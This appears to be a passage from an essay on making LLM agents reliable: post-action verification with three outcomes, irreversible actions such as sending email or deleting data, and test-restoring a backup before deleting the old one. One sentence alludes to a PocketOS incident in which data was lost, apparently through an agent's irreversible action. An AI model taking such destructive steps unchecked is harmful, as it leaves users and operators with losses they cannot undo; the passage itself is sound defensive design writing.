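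Some results take time to appear. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a check after each action with three possible answers: the action had its intended effect, it did not, or the result is not yet clear. The check only reads the system, so an agent can safely repeat it. A plan should not treat "not yet clear" as success, but treating it as failure can lead an agent to repeat a payment that has already gone through.

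An outcome check can also come too late to help. Google calls monitoring that looks only at visible symptoms "fairly useless" for problems that haven't happened yet. At PocketOS, an outcome check would have shown only that the data was gone. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives other examples of actions that later steps can't simply repair, such as sending an email, submitting an order and disclosing private information. Before such a step, the planner has to rely on cause checks and on the rules about when an agent must ask or stop.

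Many plans still have a point where checking the outcome can prevent the worst loss. In the storage-key plan, that point comes just before the last step, which deletes the previous night's backup. If a test restore of the new copy fails then, the agent can keep the old backup, even if nobody listed the cause of the failure.
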